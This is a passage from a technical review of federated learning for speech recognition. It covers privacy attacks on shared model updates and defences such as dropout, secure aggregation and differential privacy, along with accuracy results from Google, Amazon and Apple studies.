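|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 51.0% | 10.5% / 28.4% |
| Dropout of 10% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 11.9% / 28.2% |
| Dropout of 20% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.2% / 25.6% |
| Dropout of 30% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.5% / 27.1% |
| Noise multiplier 0.0001 | 21.5% | 34.8% | 14.9% / 37.6% |
| Noise multiplier 0.0005 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 15.4% / 39.4% |
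| Noise multiplier 0.001 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 19.6% / 45.3% |

Dropout of 20% stopped the attack and also improved the word error rate (WER). Adding enough noise to stop the attack nearly doubled the WER on the easier test set. That noise multiplier is still about 600 times smaller than the one in Pelikan and colleagues' calculations, and Dang and colleagues call the resulting privacy guarantee near-vacuous. Clipping alone has no effect on the attack because it shortens gradients without changing their direction, and the attack compares only directions.

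Dropout doesn't guarantee privacy, even though it seems to be a defence with no drawbacks. An attack on images has already overcome it. In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) confirmed that dropout defeats ordinary gradient matching. For one image model, 25% dropout reduced the similarity between the original and reconstructed pictures from 0.87 to 0.01, where 1 means identical. When they told the attacker which units had been off, the similarity rose to 0.93. They then built an attack that estimates the missing units together with the picture, and it reconstructed the training images with high fidelity.

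The same method may be harder to apply to speech. A recogniser typically switches off a different set of units at every time step, so the attacker would have dozens of sets to estimate for even a one-second recording. Scheliga and colleagues tested only images, so their results don't show whether speech is harder to attack this way.

### Mel-spectrograms and MFCCs

How much a gradient leaks also depends on the audio features. Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, compared two common types, Mel-spectrograms and Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). A Mel-spectrogram charts the energy in each frequency band. MFCCs, which Dang and colleagues used in their experiment, are a more compact form computed from that chart.

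Li and colleagues attacked a small model that recognises ten spoken commands, such as "yes" and "stop". Each gradient came from a single one-second recording. They recovered the features by gradient matching, then converted them into sound. The attacker didn't need to know the command in advance, because the gradient of a model that chooses from a short list reveals the command.

| Measure, over 400 recordings | Mel-spectrogram | MFCCs |
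|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility of sound made from the true features (1 is best) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Intelligibility of sound recovered from the gradient | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Speaker software matches the recovered sound to the original voice | 90.5% | 2.5% |

The attacker got almost as much from the gradient as from the features themselves when the features were Mel-spectrograms, but the sound recovered from MFCCs was badly distorted. Li and colleagues suggest that MFCC values vary so widely that small errors in the search grow into large ones.

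MFCCs are still not a reliable defence. Dang and colleagues used a different search to recover them from gradients, then identified a third of the speakers with a voiceprint model that read the features directly, without conversion to sound. The 2.5% therefore probably reflects the limits of Li and colleagues' search more than what the gradient contains. Switching to MFCCs would also mean giving up the features that most current recognisers use.

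### How realistic is reconstruction?

Both experiments made the attack easier by using very short recordings and mostly one recording per gradient. Studies of images suggest that such conditions matter a great deal. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that gradient matching has inherent limits when clients train in realistic ways, and they consider the threat to practical systems limited. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call reconstruction improbable for modern image models, even when an update covers a single picture, provided the attacker follows the protocol and has no detailed prior knowledge of the data.

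Other researchers keep extending the attacks. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists versions that handle large batches, combine leaks from several rounds or recover text. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion holds beyond images. Dang and colleagues' result is for DeepSpeech, which dates from 2014, so it may not carry over to current recognisers.

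Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. After the national privacy authority concluded that the shared model weights might expose patients' data, the providers did not extend the project.

### Recognising a speaker from a personalised model

An attacker who only wants to know who was speaking has no need to reconstruct anything. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, compared models directly. When a phone trains the shared model on Ana's voice, the model changes in a way that is characteristic of her, and the change is measurable even when the model processes other people's speech. The attack uses this in four steps:

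1. The attacker plays the same 32 minutes of speech by unrelated people to the shared model and to the model that Ana's phone sent back.
2. At each time step, the attacker records how the output of one hidden layer differs between the two models.
3. The average of these differences and their spread form a footprint of Ana's update.
4. The attacker compares footprints. If two are similar, the updates probably came from the same person.

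The team tested this on TED talks, using about four minutes of speech for each personalised model. The equal error rate (EER) was 0.86% using the first hidden layer and 20.51% using the last. A second version, which trains a neural network to recognise speakers from the differences, had an EER of 1.94% using the fifth layer. Speaker recognition systems make more errors than this on ordinary audiobook recordings, although they usually have only seconds of speech.

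The 0.86% may be unusually low. The recogniser's input included a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, which Tomashenko and colleagues suggest could explain why the first layer revealed so much. Each speaker's two sets of recordings probably also came from the same talk in many cases, and so the same room and microphone.

This attack links two updates to the same speaker, but it identifies the speaker only if the attacker already knows who sent one of them. *Federated Learning for ASR based on Wav2vec 2.0* (Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack without that requirement. The attacker needs about five minutes of speech from a known person, which is easy to find for a public speaker. They train the shared model on it and look for an update with a similar footprint.

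The EER was about 5% to 20% for the second to sixth hidden layers. It generally rose in later rounds, perhaps because the shared model had less left to learn from each speaker. These figures are rough, since each round contained only about 15 true matches on average.

### Accent, age and other traits

An attacker can learn something about a speaker even without a recording of them. In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tried to infer five traits from updates to three widely used models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. Their attacker sees the shared model and the version a phone has trained on one recording, but has no audio, transcript or other information about the speaker.

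The attacker imitates the phones by training copies of the shared model on public recordings of people whose traits are known. The attacker then calculates the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each block of parameters in a copy, which reduces Whisper's 244 million parameters to 1,916 numbers. Averaging these numbers over all the speakers in a group, such as native speakers, gives the group's typical profile. The attacker assigns a new update to the group with the closest profile.

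Guessing would be right about half the time in each of these tests.

| Trait | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Dysarthria (a speech disorder) or none | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

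Accent and age leaked most. With Wav2Vec2, the attack could also tell ten accents apart with at least 90% success for each. Sex hardly leaked, although it is among the easiest things to hear in a voice.

Al-Ali and colleagues think that a trait leaks when the model has had little training on it. Wav2Vec2 was trained on audiobooks read by native speakers, including many men and women, so an unfamiliar accent causes larger and more distinctive changes than gender does. To test this, they trained the shared model on 137 recordings covering the ten accents before the attack. The attack's success rate then fell to 20% or less for every accent. Five accents left out of the earlier tests, including Japanese and Polish, were still easy to identify with an ordinary shared model. People with rare accents would therefore have the least protection, and the recogniser may also work worst for them.

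The accent experiment is good evidence for this explanation, but it doesn't explain all the results. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of varied speech and still leaked accents at 93%. It also isn't obvious why adults aged 20 and 40 would be unfamiliar to a model trained on adults reading aloud.

The near-perfect scores for age call for particular caution because the test used only 70 men and because chatbots listening to actual recordings do much worse on age, although the chatbots had to choose among three groups. In the tests of accent, age and sex, everyone read the same text, so the attacker's practice recordings contained the same words as the target's. On real phones, people would say different things, which would probably hide some of the signal. The dysarthria test used varied sentences but had only 15 speakers.

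Updates to other speech models can reveal a speaker's sex. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, inferred it correctly 70% to 97% of the time from updates to a small model that classifies emotions. Almost all of the leaked information came from the first layer. They report that more dropout made the attack stronger, which would be a reason not to rely on dropout as a defence, but the table meant to show this repeats the results of another experiment.

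### Which defences would stop these attacks

| Attack | Recordings behind each update | Would secure aggregation stop it? | Would longer local training stop it? | Would noise added on the phone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and voiceprint (Dang and colleagues) | 1, with tests of up to 8 | Probably | Weakens it | Yes, at a high cost in WER |
| Reconstruction of commands (Li and colleagues) | 1 | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
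| Footprint of a model (Tomashenko and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues) | Several minutes of speech | Probably | No | Not tested |
| Traits from a recogniser (Al-Ali and colleagues) | 1 | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sex from an emotion model (Feng and colleagues) | Up to 20, or all of a client's training data | Probably | Weakens it slightly | Yes, with enough noise |

Every attack in the table targets an individual user's update, which secure aggregation would hide from the server's operator. None of the teams tested secure aggregation, but Dang and colleagues' experiments with averaged gradients suggest that reconstruction quickly becomes less accurate as more recordings are combined. On recordings of one to two seconds, the attack ranked the right speaker first 40% of the time with one recording per gradient, 19% with four and 5% with eight, even though the attacker knew every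 transcript. An attacker should be able to reconstruct very little from a sum over hundreds of users. Secure aggregation is weaker against a malicious operator, and the survey *Dealing Doubt* (2024) lists several attacks that start from securely aggregated gradients.

Longer local training helps against reconstruction but can't be relied on against the other attacks. When Dang and colleagues let the phone take eight training steps on a recording instead of one, the identification rate fell from 40% to 24.5%, though part of that drop came from a less thorough search. The steps were also tiny and all used the same recording, whereas a real phone would train on many. Local training creates the footprints that Nguyen and colleagues used, and their attack still worked when clients went over their data 20 times.

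Differential privacy can help against these attacks only if the phones add the noise, because a server that adds it has already received the clean updates.

Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested adding noise on the device as a defense against the attack that infers sex. In one typical case, with a single update, the attack's score fell from 90.7% to 60.4% at ε = 50 and to 51.9% at ε = 10, compared with 50% for guessing. The emotion recognition score fell by one to two percentage points at ε = 50 and by about three to four at ε = 10.

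Those values of ε provide little formal guarantee of privacy because the team set δ to 0.5, far above the usual limit. The measured protection also depended on how often a phone took part. When the attacker combined all of a phone's updates, the score at ε = 50 rose back to 82.3% in one test. At ε = 10 and below, the extra updates made little difference.

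## Federated training without added noise: early experiments and Amazon's system

Federated learning can make a speech recogniser less accurate even when nobody adds noise to protect privacy. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams simulated it by treating each speaker in a public dataset as a separate phone. One team matched the accuracy of central training, while another gained almost nothing from the phones' data. Amazon instead designed ILASR to train on Alexa requests in the cloud and delete the audio within ten minutes. Google trains some speech models on users' phones, but it still trains most of them on recordings on its servers.

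### Why speech is hard to train on phones

A data centre usually shuffles all its recordings before training, so each batch is a random sample of the whole collection. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). Recordings on phones are non-IID. Ana's phone holds only her voice, with her accent, the echo of her kitchen and many calls to Doctor Meyer. Ben's recordings have a different accent, engine noise and requests for football scores. Chloe's phone holds six times as many recordings as Ana's.

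These differences matter because phones usually train for several steps before the server averages their updates. Suppose a model has one parameter, w. Its error is 2w² on Ana's recordings and ½(w − 10)² on Ben's, so the best value is 0 for Ana and 10 for Ben. The best value for both together is 2, where the errors add up to 40. If each phone trains until its own error is as low as possible, the phones send back 0 and 10, and the server averages these to 5, where the total error is 62.5. This problem is called client drift. If each phone instead takes one small step from 2, the two changes cancel and w stays at 2. Shorter local training reduces client drift but requires more rounds of communication.

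Most of the early experiments used LibriSpeech audiobooks, which are more uniform than real users' speech. *End-to-End Speech Recognition from Federated Acoustic Models* (Gao, Parcollet and colleagues, 2021) compared LibriSpeech with Common Voice, for which volunteers record sentences on their own phones and computers. Background noise varied almost twice as much between speakers in Common Voice as in LibriSpeech. The same person's recordings also differed more from each other, perhaps because people recorded in several places or on several devices.

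Memory is another obstacle. A recogniser with 130 million parameters needs about 520 megabytes at the usual four bytes per parameter. *Federated Learning of Large ASR Models in the Real World* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts the total for training at several gigabytes, because gradients and intermediate results must also be stored. Phones also lack correct transcripts to train on.

### Simulations on public recordings

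In *Training Speech Recognition Models with Federated Learning* (2020), Guliani, Beaufays and Motta of Google trained a recogniser with 122 million parameters on LibriSpeech, treating each of its 2,338 speakers as one client. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on the easier and harder test sets.

| Training | WER, easier / harder |
|---|---|
| Central | 4.8% / 12.1% |
| Federated | 6.8% / 17.2% |
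| Federated, at most 32 recordings per speaker per round | 6.2% / 14.8% |
| The same, with random noise during local training | 4.6% / 11.9% |

The limit on recordings reduces drift because each phone takes fewer steps before averaging. The noise helped more. Each phone adds small random numbers to the model's parameters during training, which discourages the model from fitting one user too closely. With this noise, removing the limit made no difference to the test results. The noise gives no differential privacy guarantee, because the phones don't clip their updates or scale the noise to the largest effect one user could have.

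Guliani and colleagues also calculated that sending the model to a phone and an update back takes about 960 MB without compression, so a round with 128 phones would transfer about 123 GB. By adjusting the training schedule, they matched central training on the easier test set and beat it on the harder one, using slightly fewer resources overall by their own measure. But they kept tuning the federated model without going back to improve the central one, which favours the federated result.

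Gao and colleagues used the more varied Common Voice recordings. For French, they trained a seed model centrally on half the data, from 117 speakers, and treated each of the other 4,095 speakers as a separate phone. They needed the seed model because every attempt to train from scratch ended with a word error rate above 100%. Most phones held only a few minutes of speech, too little for an untrained model to learn which sounds correspond to which letters.

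To limit the influence of poor recordings, the researchers weighted each phone's update by e^(1 − WER) instead of by its number of recordings. If one phone had a WER of 20% and another had a WER of 100%, the first would get 69% of their combined weight and the second 31%. This method lowered the French WER from 23.24% to 22.82%. A high WER can come from a noisy microphone or from an accent that the model handles badly, so the method risks giving less weight to the speakers who most need the model to improve.

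The French seed model had a WER of 25.26%, and central training on all the data reached 20.18%, so federated training closed about half the gap. In Italian, with 649 phones, it closed about a quarter. When the team divided the French speakers among ten clients, as if ten organisations were training together, the WER was 20.99%, so mixing many speakers within each client avoids most of the accuracy loss.

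Part of the improvement came from the server, which trained on a small batch of its own data after every round. In Italian, the federated model beat a seed model that had continued training centrally on the phones' recordings, a result Gao and colleagues attribute to the server's extra training. After training, about 500 French clients still had a WER above 100% on their own test recordings, though some of these tests had only two sentences.

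Yu, Freiwald and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning in ASR*, had less success. They trained a seed model on 134.5 hours of LibriSpeech, then continued training on 1,372 phones holding another 367.8 hours. For speakers who were not in the training data, the WER fell from 8.98% to 8.81%, while central training on all the data reached 6.08%. The test set contained about an hour of speech, so the improvement amounts to roughly 20 words. Even for speakers who had contributed data, the WER fell only from 6.94% to 6.86%.

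More communication did not lower the error rate. Reaching 8.81% took 4,758 GB of transfers, while averaging after every small batch took 13,319 GB and gave 8.93%. Yu and colleagues suspect that averaging many different updates makes the resulting change too small.

Azam, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple showed in *Importance of Smoothness Induced by Optimizers in FL4ASR* (2023) that federated training depends heavily on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model. Yu's server averaged the phones' models. An adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, instead treats the average update as a gradient and uses earlier updates to set the step size for each parameter. Guliani and colleagues had also used an adaptive optimiser.

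Azam and colleagues also replaced plain gradient descent on the phones with LAMB, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each layer. In training that started from a seed model and used five phones per round, this lowered the WER from 6.44% to 5.18% on LibriSpeech's easier test set and from 17.01% to 13.44% on the harder one. LAMB made the phones' updates more alike, so they conflicted less when averaged. But it needs four times as much memory as plain gradient descent, and phones have limited memory.

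Their best model reached 3.96% and 10.29%, compared with 2.96% and 8.14% for central training. They trained it from scratch, which Gao and colleagues had found impossible, using 15 phones per round for 8,000 rounds. Each speaker's phone took part in about 51 rounds on average and trained on its recordings ten times per round, or about 500 times in total. A real phone would have to keep its recordings for a long time to do this.

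| Simulation | Clients | WER of seed model | WER after federated training | WER of central training on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guliani and colleagues, LibriSpeech | 2,338 | – | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, French | 4,095 | 25.26% | 22.82% | 20.18% |
| Gao and colleagues, Italian | 649 | 25.90% | 23.86% | 17.40% |
| Yu and colleagues, LibriSpeech, new speakers | 1,372 | 8.98% | 8.81% | 6.08% |
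| Azam and colleagues, LibriSpeech | 2,338 | – | 3.96% | 2.96% |

Of the teams in the table, only Guliani's matched central training, but its central model was much weaker than Apple's on the same test. Apple's federated model made fewer errors than either of Google's, although the gap between Apple's federated and central models was wider. Pelikan and colleagues later came closer to central training on Apple's benchmark.

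### Amazon's ILASR

In 2022, Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, in *ILASR*, described a way for Amazon to keep updating Alexa's recogniser without storing new recordings or having people transcribe them. Training on phones or smart speakers seemed impractical because of their limited memory and computing power, so the training runs in Amazon's cloud:

1. Alexa devices send encrypted audio to the cloud.
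2. The system selects some of the recordings, either at random or by criteria such as rare words and how confident the recogniser was.
3. A larger recogniser, the teacher, transcribes them. The smaller recogniser being trained, the student, treats these transcripts as correct.
4. Each of about 200 servers computes an update from its share of the recordings. The system combines the updates and then discards them.
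5. The system deletes the audio within ten minutes of receiving it.
6. If the new model does worse on a test set, the system goes back to the previous one.

Amazon still used human transcripts to train the teacher and to measure the results. The teacher had been trained on 480,000 hours of speech up to the end of 2020, including 120,000 hours that people had transcribed.

The team tested the method on 180,000 hours of Alexa audio from January to June 2021, prepared as offline datasets with identifying details removed. They could therefore compare training in chronological order with training in random order, which would be impossible if each day's audio had been deleted within minutes. The results show how well the training method works, but they don't demonstrate six months of training with immediate deletion.

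Chennupati and colleagues report only relative changes in WER. Some versions also trained on a sample of older, human-transcribed recordings, a technique called replay.

| Test recordings | Change in WER with replay | Change in WER without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that became common in 2021 | 20.1% lower | 24.0% lower |
| April to June 2021 | 2.7% lower | 3.1% lower |
| January to March 2021 | 1.3% lower | 1.5% lower |
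| General requests, 2020 | No change | 0.7% higher |
| General requests, 2018–2019 | 1.2% higher | 2.6% higher |
| Messages, 2018–2019 | 2.8% higher | 3.4% higher |

The gains of 20% or more apply only to a test set chosen for words and phrases that had become at least five times as common as in 2020. For ordinary requests, the main benefit was keeping up with changes in what people say.

The losses on older recordings are an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data. Replay reduced the losses, but it requires Amazon to keep some old recordings. A separate test covered January to September 2020. Accuracy on requests from the first half of the year rose, then slipped as training moved on to later months, but stayed above its starting point.

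The age of the teacher's training data also mattered. On requests from early 2021, a student with 60 million parameters improved by 7.8% with the newest teacher and by 2.9% with one trained only on data up to 2019. These gains are larger than those in the table because the students started from a weaker model. On messages from 2018 and 2019, the older teacher produced the better student. A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes, which go uncorrected without human transcripts.

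### How ILASR differs from on-device federated learning

ILASR uses the same averaging methods as federated learning, but its clients are Amazon's own servers. Each server can hold recordings from many people, so client drift should be a smaller problem than with one speaker per phone. Very large batches made the improvement only slightly smaller. On requests from early 2021, it was 2.7% with 9,000 recordings per update and 2.2% with 307,000.

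In on-device federated learning, the company doesn't receive the audio for training, though its server may receive updates that reveal something about the speaker. With ILASR, Amazon receives the audio, so users have to trust the company to delete it and to keep employees and intruders from accessing it until then. Secure aggregation would add little privacy to ILASR, because it would hide updates from an operator that already has the recordings used to compute them.

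ILASR would still do away with the long storage and human review of recordings, two causes of the lawsuits against voice assistants. It does not prevent accidental recordings. Its training also adds no noise for differential privacy, so the finished model could retain names or other details after the audio is deleted.

### Learning from audio without transcripts

Amazon researchers also tested a method that needs no teacher. In *Federated Representation Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Ramesh, Chennupati and colleagues first trained only the encoder, which learned to predict what comes next in a recording by telling the true continuation from false ones. This training doesn't require transcripts.

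The team simulated this with 52,000 hours of audiobooks from 6,845 speakers. Each round involved 48 or 70 clients, and each recording was used only once. They then trained the full recogniser centrally on 960 hours of transcribed speech.

| Training of the encoder | WER, easier / harder |
|---|---|
| None before the transcribed speech | 7.24% / 18.42% |
| Central, 52,000 hours | 6.07% / 16.21% |
| Federated, 52,000 hours, 70 clients per round | 6.05% / 16.21% |

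Federated training did not reduce accuracy here, even though each client's data came from a single speaker. This is likely because each client computed an update from only one batch before the server combined the results, so the clients' models had little opportunity to drift apart. This method requires frequent communication, about 22,000 rounds for a single pass over the data.

The encoder also helped with French. After training on 215 hours of transcribed French, a recogniser with the federated encoder had a WER of 34.25%, compared with 34.6% for the central encoder and 42.73% with no earlier training. When both encoders were first trained on untranscribed French, the central one did better, with a WER of 32.6% compared with 34.12%. The final stage of training in all these tests used transcribed speech held centrally, so this method reduces the need for private recordings on a server only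 if that speech comes from another source.

### Google's training on users' phones

Xiao and colleagues trained a recogniser with about 130 million parameters on real users' phones, including Google Pixels. They got their labels from users' corrections. If a user says "covid", the phone transcribes it as "covert" and the user corrects it, the phone has the audio and a probably correct transcript.

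The server selected phones that had stored such corrections, 128 per round. Each phone discarded implausible ones, for example where the user had accidentally produced "covertcovid". The server then gave more weight to corrections of words that were rare or that the recogniser often got wrong:

weight = (1 − accuracy on the word) / frequency of the word

If a word makes up 1% of corrections and the recogniser gets it right half the time, its weight is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If a word makes up 10% and the recogniser gets it right 90% of the time, its weight is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. When a correction contains several such words, their weights are added together.

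On recordings containing the corrected words, the seed model had a WER of 17.5%. Ordinary federated training lowered it only to 17.2%, and selecting and filtering the corrections brought it to 16.9%. Weighting by frequency gave 16.4%, and weighting by both frequency and accuracy gave 14.9%. The WER across all test sets stayed at 4.4% only because the team stopped before further training raised it.

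To save memory, the phones trained only the decoder and the encoder's top layer, and stored the frozen layers at lower precision. This reduced peak memory from 1.34 GB to 727 MB and the upload from 72 MB to 29 MB. The download grew from 200 MB to 231 MB because the trainable layers needed full precision.

Giving rare words more weight helps the model recognize them, but it could increase the risk to privacy because rare words include surnames. It also works against the purpose of clipping. Xiao and colleagues used differential privacy to count how often words occurred, but their training algorithm does not clip the model updates or add noise to them.

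### Federated learning in speech products

| System | Where the training takes place | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guliani, Gao, Yu, Azam and Ramesh, each with colleagues | Data centres, with public recordings | Simulations |
| ILASR | Amazon's servers | Designed for production, with published tests on prepared Alexa datasets |
| Xiao and colleagues | Users' phones | Experiment with real users |
| Voice typing in Gboard | Users' phones | In use, on by default |
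| "Hey Google" detection | Users' devices | In use, off by default |

The published experiments from Apple and Amazon don't show that either company uses on-device federated learning for a deployed recogniser. Google writes in its help page on speech models that "conventional learning is how most of our speech models are trained". In conventional learning, Google stores audio on its servers with users' consent, and people transcribe some of it. For recognisers that run on its servers, Google also uses "ephemeral learning", which resembles ILASR. The audio stays in short-term memory for a few minutes while a model trains on it, and no human can access it.

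Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning for both typing and dictation. According to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Gboard saves audio and transcripts on the phone and trains only when the phone is charging, connected to wi-fi and not in use. Users can turn this off. They can also donate short clips of their speech, which Google keeps for up to 18 months and human reviewers may hear. In an earlier version of the Gboard help page, Google wrote that ephemeral learning happened automatically and that users could not turn it off.

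Google also uses federated learning to help its Assistant detect "Hey Google", a much narrower task than transcription. This began with a few Pixel owners in March 2021, according to *Google Assistant is Learning to Limit Accidental Activation on Android* (2021), an article on the news site Voicebot. Users have to turn it on. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* explains that the device may then save up to 20 recordings a day of sounds that almost activated the Assistant, and keep them for up to 63 days. These recordings don't go to Google, but someone with access to the device might be able to obtain them. Audio that activates the Assistant, even by mistake, may still go to Google's servers.

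Google asks people for consent before using their audio from Gemini, its newer assistant, to improve its services. Human reviewers also see some chats, which Google keeps for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports user-level differential privacy for more than 30 Gboard language models used for typing, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Google's help pages on speech models and Gboard dictation give no ε, so users cannot tell from them whether, or how strictly, the training limits what a speech model can reveal about one person.

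## Apple's benchmark for private federated speech recognition

Pelikan and colleagues, a mostly Apple team, trained a large speech recogniser with both federated learning and user-level differential privacy, and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. They report that the privacy noise raises the word error rate (WER) by 1.3 percentage points at ε = 7.2, or by 4.6 points at ε = 4.5. Both ε values are calculated for the same training with far more users, about 70 million for ε = 7.2 and 7 million for ε = 4.5, on the assumption that the WER would stay the same. The model they trained has an ε of about 120 million, which is too high to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

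### The model and the data

The recogniser is a transformer, a neural network built from a stack of similar blocks. It has 36 blocks and 255 million parameters. Each block contains attention layers, which combine information from different moments of a recording, and two larger MLP layers, which process each moment separately. Small LayerNorm layers keep the values passed between these layers in a workable range. The model outputs letters using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), without a language model.

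Most earlier work on private federated learning used models of up to 30 million parameters. Pelikan and colleagues chose a larger one because large models are easier to train well. With a small model, it would have been hard to tell whether a poor result came from the federated training or from the model's size.

Apple's researchers first trained a seed model centrally, without added noise, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks from 251 readers. They then treated each of 34,753 English speakers in Common Voice, who recorded about 1,600 hours of speech in total, as a separate phone. Speakers have 2.8 minutes of audio on average, but individual totals range from about one second to 84 hours. Each user's update counts equally, because weighting updates by the amount of data would set no fixed limit on one person's influence.

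Training stopped after about 2,000 rounds. Most of the models were still improving, but in practice every round takes time and adds to the privacy loss. With 64 users per round and no noise, another 2,000 rounds would have lowered the WER from 22.0% to 20.2%.

### Results without noise

The table shows the WER on Common Voice's English test set after 2,000 rounds without privacy noise.

| Data for the seed model | Seed model alone | 8 users per round | 64 users | 256 users | Central training |
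|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66.7% | 38.0% | 25.7% | 18.2% |
| 5% of Common Voice speakers | 36.4% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| 10% of Common Voice speakers | 27.9% | 24.4% | 20.1% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
| LibriSpeech, 100 hours | 61.2% | 28.8% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 31.5% | 23.5% | 18.8% | 16.6% | 17.2% |

Larger cohorts helped in every case, partly because the model trains on more speech. With 8 users per round, 2,000 rounds include at most 16,000 of the 34,753 users, so more than half never take part.

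The seed model matters about as much as the cohort. The one trained on 960 hours of audiobooks made more errors at the start than the one trained on a tenth of the Common Voice speakers, but fewer by the end. This helps privacy, because the guarantee doesn't cover the seed model's training data, and audiobooks are already public. Stopping the seed model's training early makes the final model much less accurate. With 32 users per round, the WER was 23.9% with the full 100-hour seed model and 38.2% with a version stopped after 70 training steps.

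Pelikan and colleagues summarise the gap to central training as 0.3 to 1.4 points at worst, but that range applies to the better seed models with large cohorts. The gap was 3.8 points when the seed model was trained on 5% of the speakers, and 7.5 points without a seed model.

The central models also improved when the team tripled the amount of audio in each training batch, reaching 15.6% from the 100-hour seed model and 14.8% from the 960-hour one. Federated training improved with larger cohorts, reaching 17.8% from the 100-hour seed model with 2,048 users per round and 15.4% from the 960-hour one with 5,120, but both results were still worse than central training with the larger batches.

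To measure how much the differences between users matter, the team reassigned every recording to a random user, so that each simulated phone held a mixture of voices. With 16 users per round and the 100-hour seed model, the WER on Common Voice fell from 26.3% to 25.0%. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, without a seed model and with 8 users per round, it fell from 17.5% to 14.0%. The larger gain on LibriSpeech is odd, since its readers resemble each other more than Common Voice's volunteers do. It is possibly because a LibriSpeech reader has about 25 minutes of audio, enough for some 40 training steps per round, which gives the phones' models more time to drift apart.

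The team also tried FedProx, which penalises each phone's model for moving far from the shared model. It usually helped, but rarely by much, and the best penalty strength ranged from 0.00001 to 1 across experiments. That range would make FedProx awkward to tune in a private system, where trying out settings on users' data adds to the privacy loss.

The settings chosen for English also worked well for French and German. With 128 users per round and seed models trained on a tenth of the speakers, federated training reached word error rates of 13.1% for French and 9.3% for German, compared with 12.6% and 9.2% for central training. Pelikan and colleagues think the two languages are easier because their spelling follows their pronunciation more closely. The French and German datasets also have only about 7,000 speakers each, so each speaker takes part more often over the same number of rounds.

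### Clipping each layer separately

Global clipping, the usual way to clip an update to length C, shrinks every layer's part of the update by the same factor. This works badly if some layers change much more than others. In the English model, the updates to the LayerNorm layers were about ten times as long as those to the attention layers.

In a toy model with one LayerNorm layer and one attention layer, the updates might have lengths 10 and 1. Their total length is √(10² + 1²), or about 10. If C is 1, global clipping divides both updates by about 10, which leaves lengths of about 1.0 and 0.1. If the noise added to each layer has length 0.2, the LayerNorm update is about five times as long as its noise, but the attention update is only about half as long.

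Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit. With two layers, each limit is 1/√2, or 0.71, so both updates shrink to 0.71 and are 3.5 times as long as the noise. Their combined length is still √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1, so the same noise gives the same privacy. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for End-to-End ASR* (Likhomanenko, Talwar and colleagues, 2025), a set of conference slides on the study, describes this as a better signal-to-noise ratio.

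Pelikan and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the total. For a model with H layers, where layer h has d_h parameters and the whole model has D, the limits are

uniform: C_h = C / √H

by size: C_h = C × √(d_h / D)

In both cases the squares of the limits add up to C², so no update can be longer than C.

Setting each layer's limit by its size makes sense because larger layers receive more noise. If the noise on each parameter has standard deviation σ × C, the noise in layer h has a length of about σ × C × √d_h. The ratio of the layer's limit to this length is 1 / (σ × √D), the same for every layer. The uniform version gives a tiny LayerNorm layer the same limit as an MLP layer with more than two million parameters, although the MLP layer receives far more noise.

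Global clipping shortens every layer's update by the same factor, so large updates in some layers cause small updates in others to be shortened too. The average update in this experiment had a length of 0.7, and the clipping limit C was 0.01, so global clipping made every layer's update about 70 times shorter. Per-layer clipping leaves a layer's update unchanged if it is already below that layer's own limit.

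This explanation is incomplete. To find out which layers are most sensitive to noise, the team added it to one group of parameters at a time. Noise in the MLP layers caused most of the increase in WER, while noise in the attention layers raised it only marginally. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, but the attention layers hold nearly all the rest, so size alone can't explain such a large difference. Halving the noise in the MLP layers helped a great deal, but giving them a larger share of the clipping limit did not, so the team had no simple way to use the finding.

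McMahan and colleagues had proposed per-layer clipping in 2017 but saw little benefit in their smaller language model. In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, Luque, López and Sant (2026) found that it also fails in larger systems that join an encoder to a language model, when the two components' updates differ tenfold in length.

### The LAMB optimiser

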